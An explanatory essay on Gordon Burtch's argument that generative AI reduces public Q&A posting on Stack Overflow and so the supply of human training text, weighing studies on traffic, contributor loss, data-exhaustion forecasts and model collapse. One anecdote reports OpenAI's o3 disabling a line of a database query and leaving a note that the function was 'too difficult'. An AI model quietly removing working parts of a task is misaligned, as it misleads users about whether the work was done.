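# Gordon Burtch's argument that generative AI shrinks the supply of human-written training data

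## What did Burtch argue about AI and its training data?

Gordon Burtch is a professor of information systems at Boston University who studies why people contribute to websites, usually for no pay. Boston University's *Gordon Burtch* page lists an experiment with peer awards on the discussion site Reddit and an estimate of what volunteer moderators gain in their careers. In 2023 and 2024, he and two Boston University colleagues, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen, found that visits and questions fell on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, learn from text that people wrote in public. The three reasoned that if people ask chatbots instead of each other, they leave less of that text for later models to learn from.

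### How a question-and-answer site becomes training data

Stack Overflow opened in 2008. A programmer posts a narrow question and tags it by topic, other users answer, and readers vote the answers up or down. The asker can mark one answer as accepted. Up-votes earn an author reputation points, and the exchange stays online under a licence that lets anyone copy and reuse it. By June 2025 the archive held more than 24 million questions and 36 million answers. Burtch calls sites like this online knowledge communities.

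Such an archive suits language models unusually well. Developers train a model by having it repeatedly predict the next word or word fragment in a huge body of text, its training data. According to *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), modern collections contain trillions of these fragments, most of them from the public internet. Little of the internet is written as conversation, but forum threads are. Kandpal and colleagues included Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, in their collection partly because question-and-answer threads can help a model follow a dialogue and answer questions. Users have also already rated the answers by voting on them. In the version that *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) documents, each question comes with its answers in order of votes, with the accepted answer first.

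Votes can also serve as training labels. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), researchers at the AI company Anthropic scored each Stack Exchange answer by taking the base-2 logarithm of one plus its up-votes, rounding the result, and adding a point if the asker had accepted the answer. An accepted answer with seven up-votes, for example, scores 4. The researchers then paired answers to the same question that had different scores, and used the resulting 5.8 million pairs to train models to predict which replies people prefer. The programmers who voted had produced these labels as a by-product of helping each other. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told Business Insider that some of the new models came with an explicit acknowledgement of the site as a primary source.

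Burtch is concerned about the new text people add each month. ChatGPT took nothing out of what they had already written, so a developer training a model in 2030 can still use an answer from 2012. But programming keeps changing, and old threads won't cover a tool that comes out next year.

Stack Overflow is also part of what writers on internet policy call the digital commons, online knowledge that anyone may read and reuse and that many contributors maintain. A commons lasts only while enough of the people who benefit from it keep adding to it. Open Future's *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026) argues that AI systems consume the commons on a massive scale and fail to return the value that sustains it. Burtch makes the narrower claim that AI companies may be eroding a resource they need.

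### Three versions of the claim

Burtch, Lee and Chen made the boldest version of the argument first, in *The Consequences of Generative AI for UGC and Online Community Engagement*, a working paper of June 2023 ("UGC" is user-generated content). At the end of the paper, they warned that because generative AI learns from what humans put on the internet, a decline in good human contributions might eventually exhaust the available material and leave AI able to "only marginally improve beyond existing online data".

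They also described a feedback loop in which people who come to depend on AI may learn and explore less on their own. Fewer new insights then enter the public record, the knowledge inside AI systems goes out of date, and the shortage of human insight makes the problem worse. The authors hedged this conjecture heavily and granted that the future need not unfold that way. Their data provide no evidence for or against it. It appears in a closing discussion, a few lines after a comparison with people who lose spatial awareness by following navigation devices. "Exhaust" is also a slightly odd word here, since training on a text does not use it up, although developers can run out of text they have not yet used.

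In March 2024 the same three authors published a column, "Generative AI Degrades Online Communities", in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a professional society for computing. They wrote that the quality of what models can produce from public data "appears to be peaking". They cited work that had found the output of GPT, the model family behind ChatGPT, getting worse, and repeated a suggestion that this was because users were posting GPT's text online and developers were then collecting it as training data. They were wrong about the trend, since later models went far beyond those of early 2024.

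The column's point about incentives has held up better. Burtch and his co-authors observed that if AI companies need fresh human writing, they have "a vested interest" in keeping people contributing, and their incentives may line up with society's. They called this an ironic twist. It is less reassuring than it sounds, because when all developers share an interest, no single developer has much reason to act on it.

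The peer-reviewed paper, *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024), appeared two months later in *Scientific Reports* and is the most guarded of the three. It discusses training data in only one paragraph, near the end. Burtch, Lee and Chen wrote that, to the extent that people contribute less to open communities, this will reinforce other researchers' worries about the volume of data available for training. It may also undermine the long-term licensing agreements that AI developers had recently signed with community websites, presumably because buyers of continuing access get less for their money when people post less. Developers may then have to find other sources of data.

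That paragraph doesn't include the claims about a ceiling on improvement, a loop of ageing knowledge, or a peak. Developers who "may have to find other sources" could find them, and models could keep improving as before. The prediction that AI will stall comes from the working paper, even when people cite the 2024 paper for it.

A month after the working paper, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) independently raised the same training-data problem in the opening summary of their study, which covered the same website around the same event. They also made explicit a point that Burtch leaves implicit, that people still ask their questions but put them to a chatbot in private. In INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing*, del Rio-Chanona warned that "there may not be enough public data to train models in the future".

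### The argument in four premises

Burtch and his colleagues never set the argument out step by step. In order, it goes like this:

1. People put to chatbots questions that they would otherwise have asked in public.
2. With fewer questions and fewer readers, volunteers write fewer good answers.
3. The text that goes unwritten would have been useful for training later models.
4. Nothing else replaces it.

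Therefore later models improve less than they would have done.

The conclusion is a comparison with a world in which people had kept writing. It could hold even if models improved every year, so a better model does not refute it. For the same reason, it is hard to confirm. It is also much weaker than the working paper's picture of AI that barely improves.

Burtch's data test only Premise 1. Burtch and colleagues compared activity on Stack Overflow with an estimate of what it would have been without ChatGPT, and found that daily visits were about 12% lower and that questions had also fallen. They found no detectable decline on Reddit forums about the same programming topics, which they attributed to stronger social ties there. His results therefore show substitution (asking a chatbot instead of people) at one site but not the other.

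Premise 2 depends on why anyone answers strangers' questions for free. People who ask mostly want information, which a chatbot can supply, but people who answer have more mixed motives. In the working paper, Burtch and colleagues used earlier research to single out two of these, status among peers and career advancement. Both rewards grow with the number of people who see an answer. As readers leave for chatbots, a good answer brings its author less recognition and less notice from employers, so some experts stop writing. Burtch and colleagues added that experts might also stop if they came to think the chatbot's answers were good enough.

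As evidence of the link between audience and effort, they cited a natural experiment, a case where events outside the researchers' control changed one thing and left others alone. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, studied Chinese Wikipedia after a block cut off some of its contributors. Those who were not blocked cut their contributions by 42.8% on average, although economic theory about public goods suggests that people in a smaller group should contribute more because they have fewer others to rely on. Zhang and Zhu attributed the drop to social benefits that grow with the size of the group, and the contributors who valued those benefits most cut back the most.

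This is good evidence that a shrinking group can discourage the people left in it. It is less clear how far this applies to Stack Overflow, because the block forced people out, whereas chatbots draw them away with an alternative that answerers can use too. The working paper acknowledges this objection to its own argument, since volunteers may answer more if AI makes answering easier. It cites an experiment in which programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a task 55% faster. But it also notes that such tools tend to help less skilled workers most, and they are the least able to catch a chatbot's mistakes.

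Their only data on premise 2 are votes. In the working paper, they estimated that after ChatGPT's release, answers with any votes became about two percentage points more likely, on average, to end up with more down-votes than up-votes. They thought the likely cause was users posting poor chatbot answers, because down-votes rose most in topics such as Azure and Docker, where ChatGPT was presumably weak and the number of questions had hardly fallen. In their later Communications of the ACM column, they blamed falling participation instead. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also attributed the rise to "a shrinking crowd" in *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities*, the slides for a lecture Burtch gave that June.

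The idea that a lost audience made answers worse depends on the later explanation, but the working paper's results by topic fit the earlier one better, because answers fared worst in the topics that the fewest askers had left. The *Scientific Reports* paper also concedes that votes may reflect things other than quality. There is some sign that answers got worse, but little evidence that a lost audience was the reason.

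Premises 3 and 4 are inferences. Premise 3 has some indirect support, because questions fell most in topics with plenty of public code and busy Reddit forums, as expected if models do best where they have the most training data. That suggests that past public text was useful, but it does not show that new text would have been. Another result from the same paper counts against premise 3. Newer users were the most likely to leave, and the remaining questions contained more long words, the paper's rough proxy for complexity. The missing questions therefore seem disproportionately simple, and the archive may already answer simple questions many times over. Burtch offered no evidence for premise 4, and his remark about alternative data sources leaves it open.

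### Running out, contamination and withdrawal

Discussions of AI and its data often merge three worries, and Burtch's texts touch on all of them.

One argument is that developers will run out of text, because each generation of models needs more than the last and people do not write fast enough to keep up. This could happen even without the decline in Stack Overflow's traffic. Burtch and his colleagues raised this argument in *Scientific Reports* by citing a 2022 forecast of data limits. Their own results add only the possibility that the supply will grow more slowly than the forecasters assumed.

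Contamination is a separate concern. AI-generated text mixes with human text in the material that developers collect, which may lower the quality of models trained on it. This can happen without any fall in human writing, so even a growing forum could become a worse source. The column's remark about a peak is based on this concern. In a small test of it in the working paper, Burtch and colleagues ran detection software over new Stack Overflow answers. The share flagged as machine-written rose from 1–2% before ChatGPT's release to 3.5% in the days after. It fell when the site banned ChatGPT answers on 5 December 2022, then appeared to rise again. Most of the flags from before the release were presumably false alarms, so only the rise of about two percentage points is meaningful evidence of contamination.

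Burtch's main claim is that people stop writing in public. This withdrawal would make the other problems worse by slowing the growth of the supply and raising the machine-written share of what people still post. But the claim needs its own evidence. Laboratory experiments can show that models deteriorate when they train on their own output, but not whether programmers have left a forum, and programmers may have left even if the number of web pages is growing.

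People can also withdraw from the open web without writing less overall. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Stack Overflow's Decline Signals a Bigger AI Knowledge Problem* raises the possibility that the material moves to private channels, such as company Slack workspaces and Discord groups. The explanations would then still exist, but neither developers collecting text from the open web nor other programmers with the same question could get at them.

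## Have chatbots reduced what people write in public?

Chatbots have very probably reduced what people write on Stack Overflow. Two research teams using different comparisons found that people posted less after ChatGPT came out than they otherwise would have, and new questions on the site have since almost stopped. It is less clear how much of this later collapse chatbots caused, and the evidence from other websites is weaker.

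### The missing visits

To estimate how many visits Stack Overflow lost to ChatGPT, Burtch and colleagues took daily visitor counts for 1,000 popular websites from September 2022 to March 2023. They used synthetic control, a method that builds a stand-in for one website from a weighted mix of others. They chose weights to make the mix match Stack Overflow's daily visits before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, then applied the same weights to the other websites' visits after the release. The result is a forecast of Stack Overflow's traffic without ChatGPT, and the estimated effect is the difference between that forecast and the actual traffic.

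With 1,000 candidate websites and only about 90 days to match, some mix will fit perfectly by luck. Burtch and colleagues therefore used LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero, keeping only the websites most useful for the prediction.

The stand-in closely matched Stack Overflow's traffic until the release. After that, Stack Overflow had about 1 million fewer daily visitors than forecast, a shortfall equal to 12% of its earlier traffic. In his 2024 lecture slides, Burtch gives the same 1 million shortfall as about 15%, which implies a baseline of 6.7 million daily visits instead of 8.3 million.

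The forecast relies on the assumption that weights fitted to one autumn's data still hold over Christmas and into spring. If ChatGPT also drew people away from the comparison websites, the forecast is too low and the true loss was larger than estimated.

### The missing questions

A lost visit costs the public record nothing unless the visitor would have posted something. To measure posting, Burtch and colleagues counted questions on Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics from October 2022 to mid-March 2023, and compared them with the same months a year earlier. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the earlier winter from the change in the later one. Here is an invented example for one topic:

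| Questions a week | Before 30 November | After 30 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 1,000 | 950 | −50 |
| 2022–23 | 900 | 750 | −150 |

Weekly questions fell by 150 after ChatGPT's release. But they had also fallen by 50 at the same point a year earlier, so the method attributes only the other 100 to ChatGPT. Without ChatGPT, the topic would have had 850 questions a week, so the loss was about 12%. The later year's lower starting point doesn't distort the comparison, because the method compares changes, not levels.

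The estimated decline varies between versions of the work. Burtch and colleagues put it at about 18% over four months in the June 2023 draft, "more than 10%" in their column for Communications of the ACM, and about 15% in the 2024 slides. The main text of the *Scientific Reports* paper shows the decline in a graph but gives no percentage. The draft also puts the loss at roughly 20 questions per topic per week, while the slides put it at 150. The smaller number looks like a daily count mislabeled as weekly, since 20 a day is 140 a week. Taken together, the estimates suggest a decline of between 10% and 20%.

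The topics that declined most included Python, CSS, SQL and the data-analysis library Pandas, where questions often have short, self-contained answers. Burtch and colleagues found little change for Docker, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and the business framework Spring, where the answer often depends on how a company has set up its own systems. This is some of their best evidence that ChatGPT was responsible, because general annoyance with Stack Overflow would not obviously affect Python programmers more than Azure users. But they describe the link between the declines and the amount of public training data as only a "rough correlation", and popular languages also have more beginners and more old answers to find.

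The absence of a decline on Reddit is weaker evidence than it looks. The Reddit data count posts of every kind, so more news and chatter, including chatter about ChatGPT, could have offset a drop in questions. The data also omit the forums for JavaScript, jQuery and Django, and Django was among the topics with the largest declines on Stack Overflow.

### What changed in the questions and answers

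The evidence that newer users left is a rise in the average age of the accounts used to ask questions. Account age is a rough measure of experience, because someone can register in 2015, read for years and ask their first question in 2023.

Word length is no better as a measure of complexity. The team counted words of six or more letters, but "Kubernetes" counts whether the question is easy or hard. The mix of topics had also shifted, and according to Burtch's slides, the regression did not control for topic. If Python questions disappear and Azure questions stay, average word length could rise without any topic's questions becoming harder.

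The rise in an answer's chance of a net down-vote averaged two percentage points, but Burtch and colleagues estimated it at about ten points by the end of the four months. Their regression compares answers to the same question, so only questions that drew answers both before and after the cut-off date can contribute to the estimate. Such questions are unusual on a site where most answers come quickly.

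In the slides, the decline in answer quality disappeared when Burtch and colleagues also compared each user's answers only with other answers by that user. So the mix of people answering had changed, and the regulars were not writing worse answers. Either good answerers had left or weaker ones had arrived, perhaps with a chatbot's help.

### Was ChatGPT the cause?

The number of questions on Stack Overflow began falling around 2014, long before ChatGPT, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*. Many programmers blame the site's moderators, who quickly closed questions as duplicates and could be harsh with beginners. From about 2020, programmers also joined Discord and Telegram groups, where, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, asking questions was much more relaxed.

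Subtracting the control year's drop in questions removes any drop that is the same size every winter, so a steady decline would not bias the estimate. But if the decline was already speeding up in late 2022, the estimate would include the extra loss in ChatGPT's effect. Burtch and colleagues acknowledge that their control year works only if the seasonal pattern is stable from year to year. They found no significant difference between the two years before 30 November, but they had only two months in which to detect one.

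A second team, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), avoided this assumption in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* by comparing Stack Overflow with four forums in the same weeks. They chose forums that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were programming forums, one Russian and one Chinese, in countries where OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT. The other two were mathematics forums, chosen because the free ChatGPT of the time scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school mathematics exams. The data ran from January 2022 to May 2023.

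By the end of April 2023, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these forums. The average fall over the six months was smaller, at 15%, because people took up ChatGPT gradually. Both figures combine questions and answers. For questions alone, the average fall was about 10%, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The two teams therefore agree on the direction, but the 25% figure does not confirm the size of Burtch's 10–18% estimate.

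del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call their 25% a lower bound, because some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions and used ChatGPT anyway. That is right as far as it goes. But with only one affected site in the comparison, any other trouble that hit Stack Overflow alone that winter would also count as ChatGPT's effect. The bound holds only if there was no such trouble.

They also compared individual programmers, using 89,184 responses to Stack Overflow's 2023 developer survey. Among otherwise similar programmers, ChatGPT users were 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute to the site every week. This small gap may understate the effect because people who had given up on the site were less likely to see its survey.

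The teams disagree about quality. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues judged every post by its votes five weeks after it appeared, and found no change in the share of good or bad answers. Burtch's team mentions no fixed waiting period in its draft. If answers tend to collect up-votes slowly, as later readers find them through search, the newest answers would look worst just because they were new. That could produce the rise Burtch's team found, which steepens towards the end of the window. The five-week rule makes the finding of no change more trustworthy, although neither team measured whether the answers were correct.

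I put most weight on the combination of timing and topic. Unpopular moderators could drive users away over years, but it is hard to see why they would cause a sudden loss in December 2022, mostly in the programming languages that ChatGPT knew best. Across 69 programming topics, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a correlation of −0.45 between the amount of public code in a language and the change in its posts, meaning that languages with more public code tended to lose more posts.

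### From 109,120 questions a month to 969

Both studies end in spring 2023, when chatbots were much weaker and fewer programmers used them. The share of surveyed developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Monthly counts from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the site's database, show what happened to questions. The German technology site KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) lists them:

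| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts shift a little with the date of the search. Futurism's *Stack Underflow*, for example, gives 3,607 questions for December 2025. The counts also leave out deleted questions, and moderators have had more time to delete older ones, so the true fall is probably steeper.

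Nearly half of the drop in Stack Overflow's monthly questions since their peak, about 98,000 out of 206,000, came before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots cannot have caused that part. But the earlier decline does not account for the rest. If questions had kept falling at their average pace from 2014 to 2022, the site would still have received around 66,000 in September 2026.

The gap between 66,000 and 969 can't be attributed to chatbots alone, because other things changed too. In 2023 moderators and contributors across the Stack Exchange network went on strike, in a conflict that *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (2025) traces to an emergency following the release of language models. Anyone who left over the strike left partly because of AI, but not because a chatbot had answered their question. As the site shrinks, even programmers who have never used a chatbot may leave because nobody answers their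 questions.

There is also no good comparison group left. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose not to extend their analysis past May 2023 because capable models had become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics, so none of the four control forums still worked as a control. Chatbots are the most likely main cause of the collapse since 2022, but nobody has a credible estimate of how much of it they caused.

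Stack Overflow responded to the headlines on 29 October 2026 with a post titled "The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated". The company's senior vice-president of community argued that critics were confusing "a change in how people access knowledge" with the loss of the knowledge itself, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The executive cited the company's 2026 survey, in which 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions. Developers also reported asking more advanced questions and checking AI answers on the site. More than 30,000 people took the survey, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

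The reply reasonably defends the archive and the company, which also sells software to businesses, but it does not rebut the claim that people have stopped adding to the archive. The 64% directly supports substitution. A shift towards advanced questions would not make up for the fall in total questions. Even if every question in September 2026 was advanced, there were more advanced questions than in November 2022 only if fewer than 1% of questions were advanced then.

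### Who leaves

Burtch saw newcomers leaving, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Relative to the control forums, posts by first-time posters fell by only about 8%. Posts by people with 1 to 100 earlier posts fell by more than a fifth, and posts by experts, who had over 100, fell by about 15%.

Work on other Stack Exchange sites suggests how both could be right. Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University followed seven of them from 2016 to 2025, according to SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026). On the two sites with the most code, Artificial Intelligence and Data Science, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell from 11.5% to 6.0%. Du's team concluded that AI has more effect on who returns than on who first arrives. That fits a large fall among people who had posted a few times and a small one among first-timers.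 Losing newcomers this way would also leave a site with fewer young accounts, as Burtch observed.

Du's team found no significant change in retention among users with ten or more recorded interactions. On the two code-heavy sites, their retention fell from 57.7% to 54.1%. The core can still shrink, because regulars keep leaving at the usual rate and fewer newcomers stay to replace them. On the Data Science site, the connected core shrank from 70 users in 2019 to four in 2024.

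Experts seem to be leaving Stack Overflow. Kenny Ching, at the University of Auckland, analysed 24,304 contributors over 17 months. InfrastructureNews reports that less established users tended to leave first, but that departures among users with high reputation scores sped up over time and steadily closed the gap. Burtch's study stopped after four months, so it would have caught mainly the less established users leaving.

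Ching's explanation is what he calls signal compression, in which AI makes expert and non-expert answers look alike, so real expertise gets less notice. This could discourage experts even if the audience stayed the same size. The 2023 strike is a rival explanation, since it involved the same kind of committed contributor. Experts can also write less without leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced and expert users cut back more on answers than on questions.

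### Beyond programming

Five of Du's seven sites have little to do with programming, but they also lost people. One-year retention of newcomers fell from 12.7% to 9.7% on the statistics, physics and chemistry sites, and from 6.9% to 5.1% on the cooking and travel sites. Du's team interprets the results to mean that losses were larger where a machine could more easily produce an answer and a user could more easily check it.

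The gradient is clear in percentage points, with losses of 5.5, 3.0 and 1.8, but less so relative to where each group began. Cooking and travel lost about 26% of their initial retention and the science sites about 24%, so only the code-heavy sites stand apart. Some of the decline on all seven sites may also come from a general drift away from forums, unrelated to what chatbots know.

Burtch's null result for Reddit covers only programming forums in the first months of ChatGPT. It shows that a community could stay active despite the chatbot of early 2023, which was much weaker than the chatbots of 2026. Burtch and colleagues warned that the effects might change over a longer period and differ in other fields.

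Wikipedia editors don't need someone to ask a question before they write, so the site can lose readers without an immediate drop in writing. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compare chatbots to an older problem for Wikipedia, the "paradox of re-use", in which Google's search results display facts from the site and so give people less reason to visit it. Since editors start out as readers, fewer visits could eventually mean fewer editors. That loss would come more slowly than on Stack Overflow, and the Stack Overflow figures can't be used to estimate its size.

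## Does less public writing make later models worse?

Less public writing probably makes later models a little worse, mostly on software too new for the existing archive to cover. The questions that programmers stopped posting are very little text compared with what models already learn from, and AI developers have partial substitutes for them. But the evidence on both sides is indirect, and the size of the loss is unknown.

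### Is text running out?

The forecast that Burtch and colleagues cited in *Scientific Reports* came from the research group Epoch AI. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected when training datasets, which were growing fast, would catch up with the total stock of text, which was growing slowly. It projected that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The forecasters called their assumptions unrealistic because they had ruled out any major advance in getting more from the same data. They estimated only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of AI training by 2040.

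In 2024 the same group raised its estimate of the usable stock from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion. A token is a word or part of a word, on average about 0.8 of an English word. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, gave two main reasons. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages trained models better than curated collections of books and papers, which made the usable stock about five times larger. Developers could also train on the same text several times with little harm, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five, so the 300 trillion counts some text more than once. The group now predicted that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

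Estimates of the supply of training text still differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens and describes training datasets as approaching that limit. But Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, according to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues in *Position* (2025), so developers can use more than 10 trillion.

The growth of training runs, which drives the demand for text, has also paused. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if developers balance model size and data to get the most from their computing power, the stock of text will last until someone trains a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which they expected in 2028. Under that balance, the data needed grows with the square root of the operations, so a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, a fiftieth as many, needs about a seventh of the stock, or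 42 trillion tokens. Many developers use several times more, because a smaller model trained on extra text is cheaper to run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that a run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy at least 200,000 chips, and attributes the pause to a shortage of chips and to cheaper ways of improving models, neither of which involves a shortage of text.

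Progress would not stop at once if developers used up the stock, either. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that training larger models on a fixed dataset could bring the same gains as a hundredfold increase in computing power before the benefits levelled off.

### A large stock and a small flow

Stack Overflow's archive holds about 24 million questions. Programmers would add about 1.3 million a year (5.5% of the archive) at the November 2022 rate, but they add fewer than 12,000 (0.05%) at the September 2026 rate.

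If posting had stayed at its November 2022 level until September 2026, the archive would have gained about 5 million questions. That overestimates what is missing, because posting was already declining. If each question and its answers ran to 1,000 tokens, the missing text would come to 5 billion tokens, about 0.03% of Llama 3's training data. A good forum thread is surely more useful for training than an average web page of the same length, but it would have to be enormously more useful for a loss this small to noticeably affect a model's general ability.

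The calculation is different for anything new. Suppose a programming library comes out today and attracts one in every 200 questions on the site. Its users would post about 6,500 questions in the first year at the site's 2022 rate, but only 58 at the 2026 rate. The archive can't make up the difference, because it contains nothing about the library. The same is true for a new version of an old tool, or an error that appears only when two recent products run together. Fewer questions also mean fewer answers for readers to vote on, and model developers use those votes as training labels.

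*StackOverflow's LLM-Accelerated Decline*, by Breunig, describes the kind of failure one would expect if models had less public writing to learn from. In May 2025, Breunig asked o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, to write a query that matched locations using DuckDB, a database program. The model invented a function. When he gave it the documentation, it found a real function but got the inputs wrong. On the third attempt, it disabled the line and left a note that the function was "too difficult". This suggests that access to the manual isn't always enough, but it is one anecdote about a model that others have since overtaken, and it doesn't show that more forum threads would have helped.

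### What happens when models learn from models

Contamination could also make later models worse. Its best-known form is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose quality and variety. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, produced it as follows:

1. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles.
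2. They gave the model each 64-token passage in turn and had it write the next 64 tokens. This produced an artificial collection as large as the original.
3. They trained the next model on the artificial collection.
4. They repeated the last two steps, each time with the newest model's output.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. It rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original articles. OPT-125m had scored 115 before any training on Wikipedia, so the later models still retained much of what the first had learned. But their writing deteriorated, and by the ninth generation, a model given a passage about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each round, performance fell only slightly.

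Rare material disappears first because a finite sample can miss it by chance. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 texts, a model that reproduces this frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 texts still has a 37% chance of never mentioning it. If the fact is missing, the next model trained on those texts can't learn it or pass it on. Over many generations, only the common material survives. Shumailov and colleagues identify two other sources of error, a model too simple to represent its data and a training method that learns imperfectly, and both can compound over the generations.

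The experiment does the most damage when the original data is thrown away. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested both replacing the training data with new model output in each generation and adding that output to everything already collected. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on simple children's stories. Errors rose with each generation when synthetic stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

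They then proved a matching result for linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each generation's model supplies the data for the next, with fresh noise. If the first model's expected error is 1, later errors are:

| Data used by generation *n* | Expected error | At generation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest synthetic data | *n* | 10 |
| *n* times as much data, all synthetic | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* | 2.9 |
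| The original data and all synthetic data since | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/*n*² | 1.5 |

The last sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. Each new batch of noise makes up a smaller share of the total, so it does less harm. The middle row shows that more data alone isn't enough, because error still grows without limit if the original data is missing.

This is reassuring about Stack Overflow, since its old archive still exists. But under the bound, later models can still be up to 64% worse than the first in this simple setting. The experiment is also weaker evidence about human writing than it seems, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" children's stories. In a parallel test with images of faces, models trained on accumulated data still stopped producing details such as glasses.

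Much of the dispute over model collapse is about how to define it. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation study, found eight definitions across 28 papers. When an image model's error doubled over five generations and then leveled off, one group of researchers called it collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no collapse in the same graph because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer's team considers the catastrophic forms of collapse easy to avoid under realistic conditions, but takes the loss of rare material seriously. For programmers, that material includes the obscure errors people once asked about on forums.

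Different definitions of collapse also explain why recent results seem to conflict. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* describes a proof, published in Physical Review Letters, that a single data point from outside the loop prevents collapse. The first proof concerns whether more data keeps helping, while the second concerns whether a family of simple statistical models degenerates completely. A model could avoid complete degeneration and still gain nothing from extra data.

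Neither proof establishes how much human text a large language model needs. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) treats that as an open question and cites evidence that adding small, fixed proportions of real data is not enough. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) focuses on where synthetic data comes from rather than how much is used. In its mathematical model of a network of AI systems, a system can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing, as long as none of its direct or indirect sources is unstable.

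### How a quieter forum becomes a more artificial one

A fall in human posting is different from model collapse. If programmers stopped writing and no machine-written text appeared online, AI developers could still train models on the old archive. Those models would become increasingly out of date on current software, but they would still cover the material in the archive.

Fewer human posts can raise the machine-written share of what developers collect. If a forum receives 100 human posts and 10 machine-written ones a month, the machine-written share is 9%. If human posts fall to 20 and nothing else changes, the share rises to 33%.

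Burtch's estimate of the share of Stack Overflow answers that are machine-written is early and rough. To choose a detector, he and his colleagues took 500 answers from just before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT answer the same questions, and tested which software best distinguished the two sets. A detector built for GPT-2, a much older model, did best. They found that when it labeled an answer machine-written with 99.97% confidence, it was right about 70% of the time, rising to nearly 80% at 99.98% confidence.

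The researchers used a looser threshold of 99.9% for their main result, a rise in flagged answers from 1–2% to 3.5%, and gave no accuracy figure for that threshold. Accuracy would also be lower on the real site than in their test, where half the answers came from ChatGPT. Even so, the true share of ChatGPT answers was probably larger than the two-point rise, since a detector that flags only near-certain cases misses many machine-written answers. The measurement covers only the days around the release, so it can't show how much of the site is machine-written now.

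There is better evidence for the wider web. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a modern detector over about 490,000 English-language pages. In July 2026 it flagged 10% of pages, and over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. It flagged about 1% of .com pages from before the release, which gives a rough idea of its false positive rate. The one-third figure is less reliable than the 10% because it covers only pages with a publication date in their code. According to Pew, only 10% to 15% of pages have one, and they are not a random sample.

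Developers can filter out some AI-generated text, but it isn't labelled. *SynthSentry* (2026), which covers methods for detecting synthetic text in training data, notes that code models also degrade when they learn repeatedly from their own output, and that the studies establishing model collapse offer no procedure for judging an unlabelled collection. Text from before November 2022 is therefore unusually valuable, and Shumailov and colleagues expect companies that collected web text early to have an advantage.

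### What could replace forum posts?

Private conversations with chatbots are the closest match to the lost public posts, since they contain the questions that people no longer post. Coding agents, which edit and run code for a user, leave even richer records. A forum thread may end with "that worked", whereas an agent's record can include the error message, each attempted fix and the test that finally passed. Vincent and Pham argue in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI* that effort that once went into public archives now goes into collections that AI companies control. They think the public benefits for now, because companies train models on the records and sell access cheaply.

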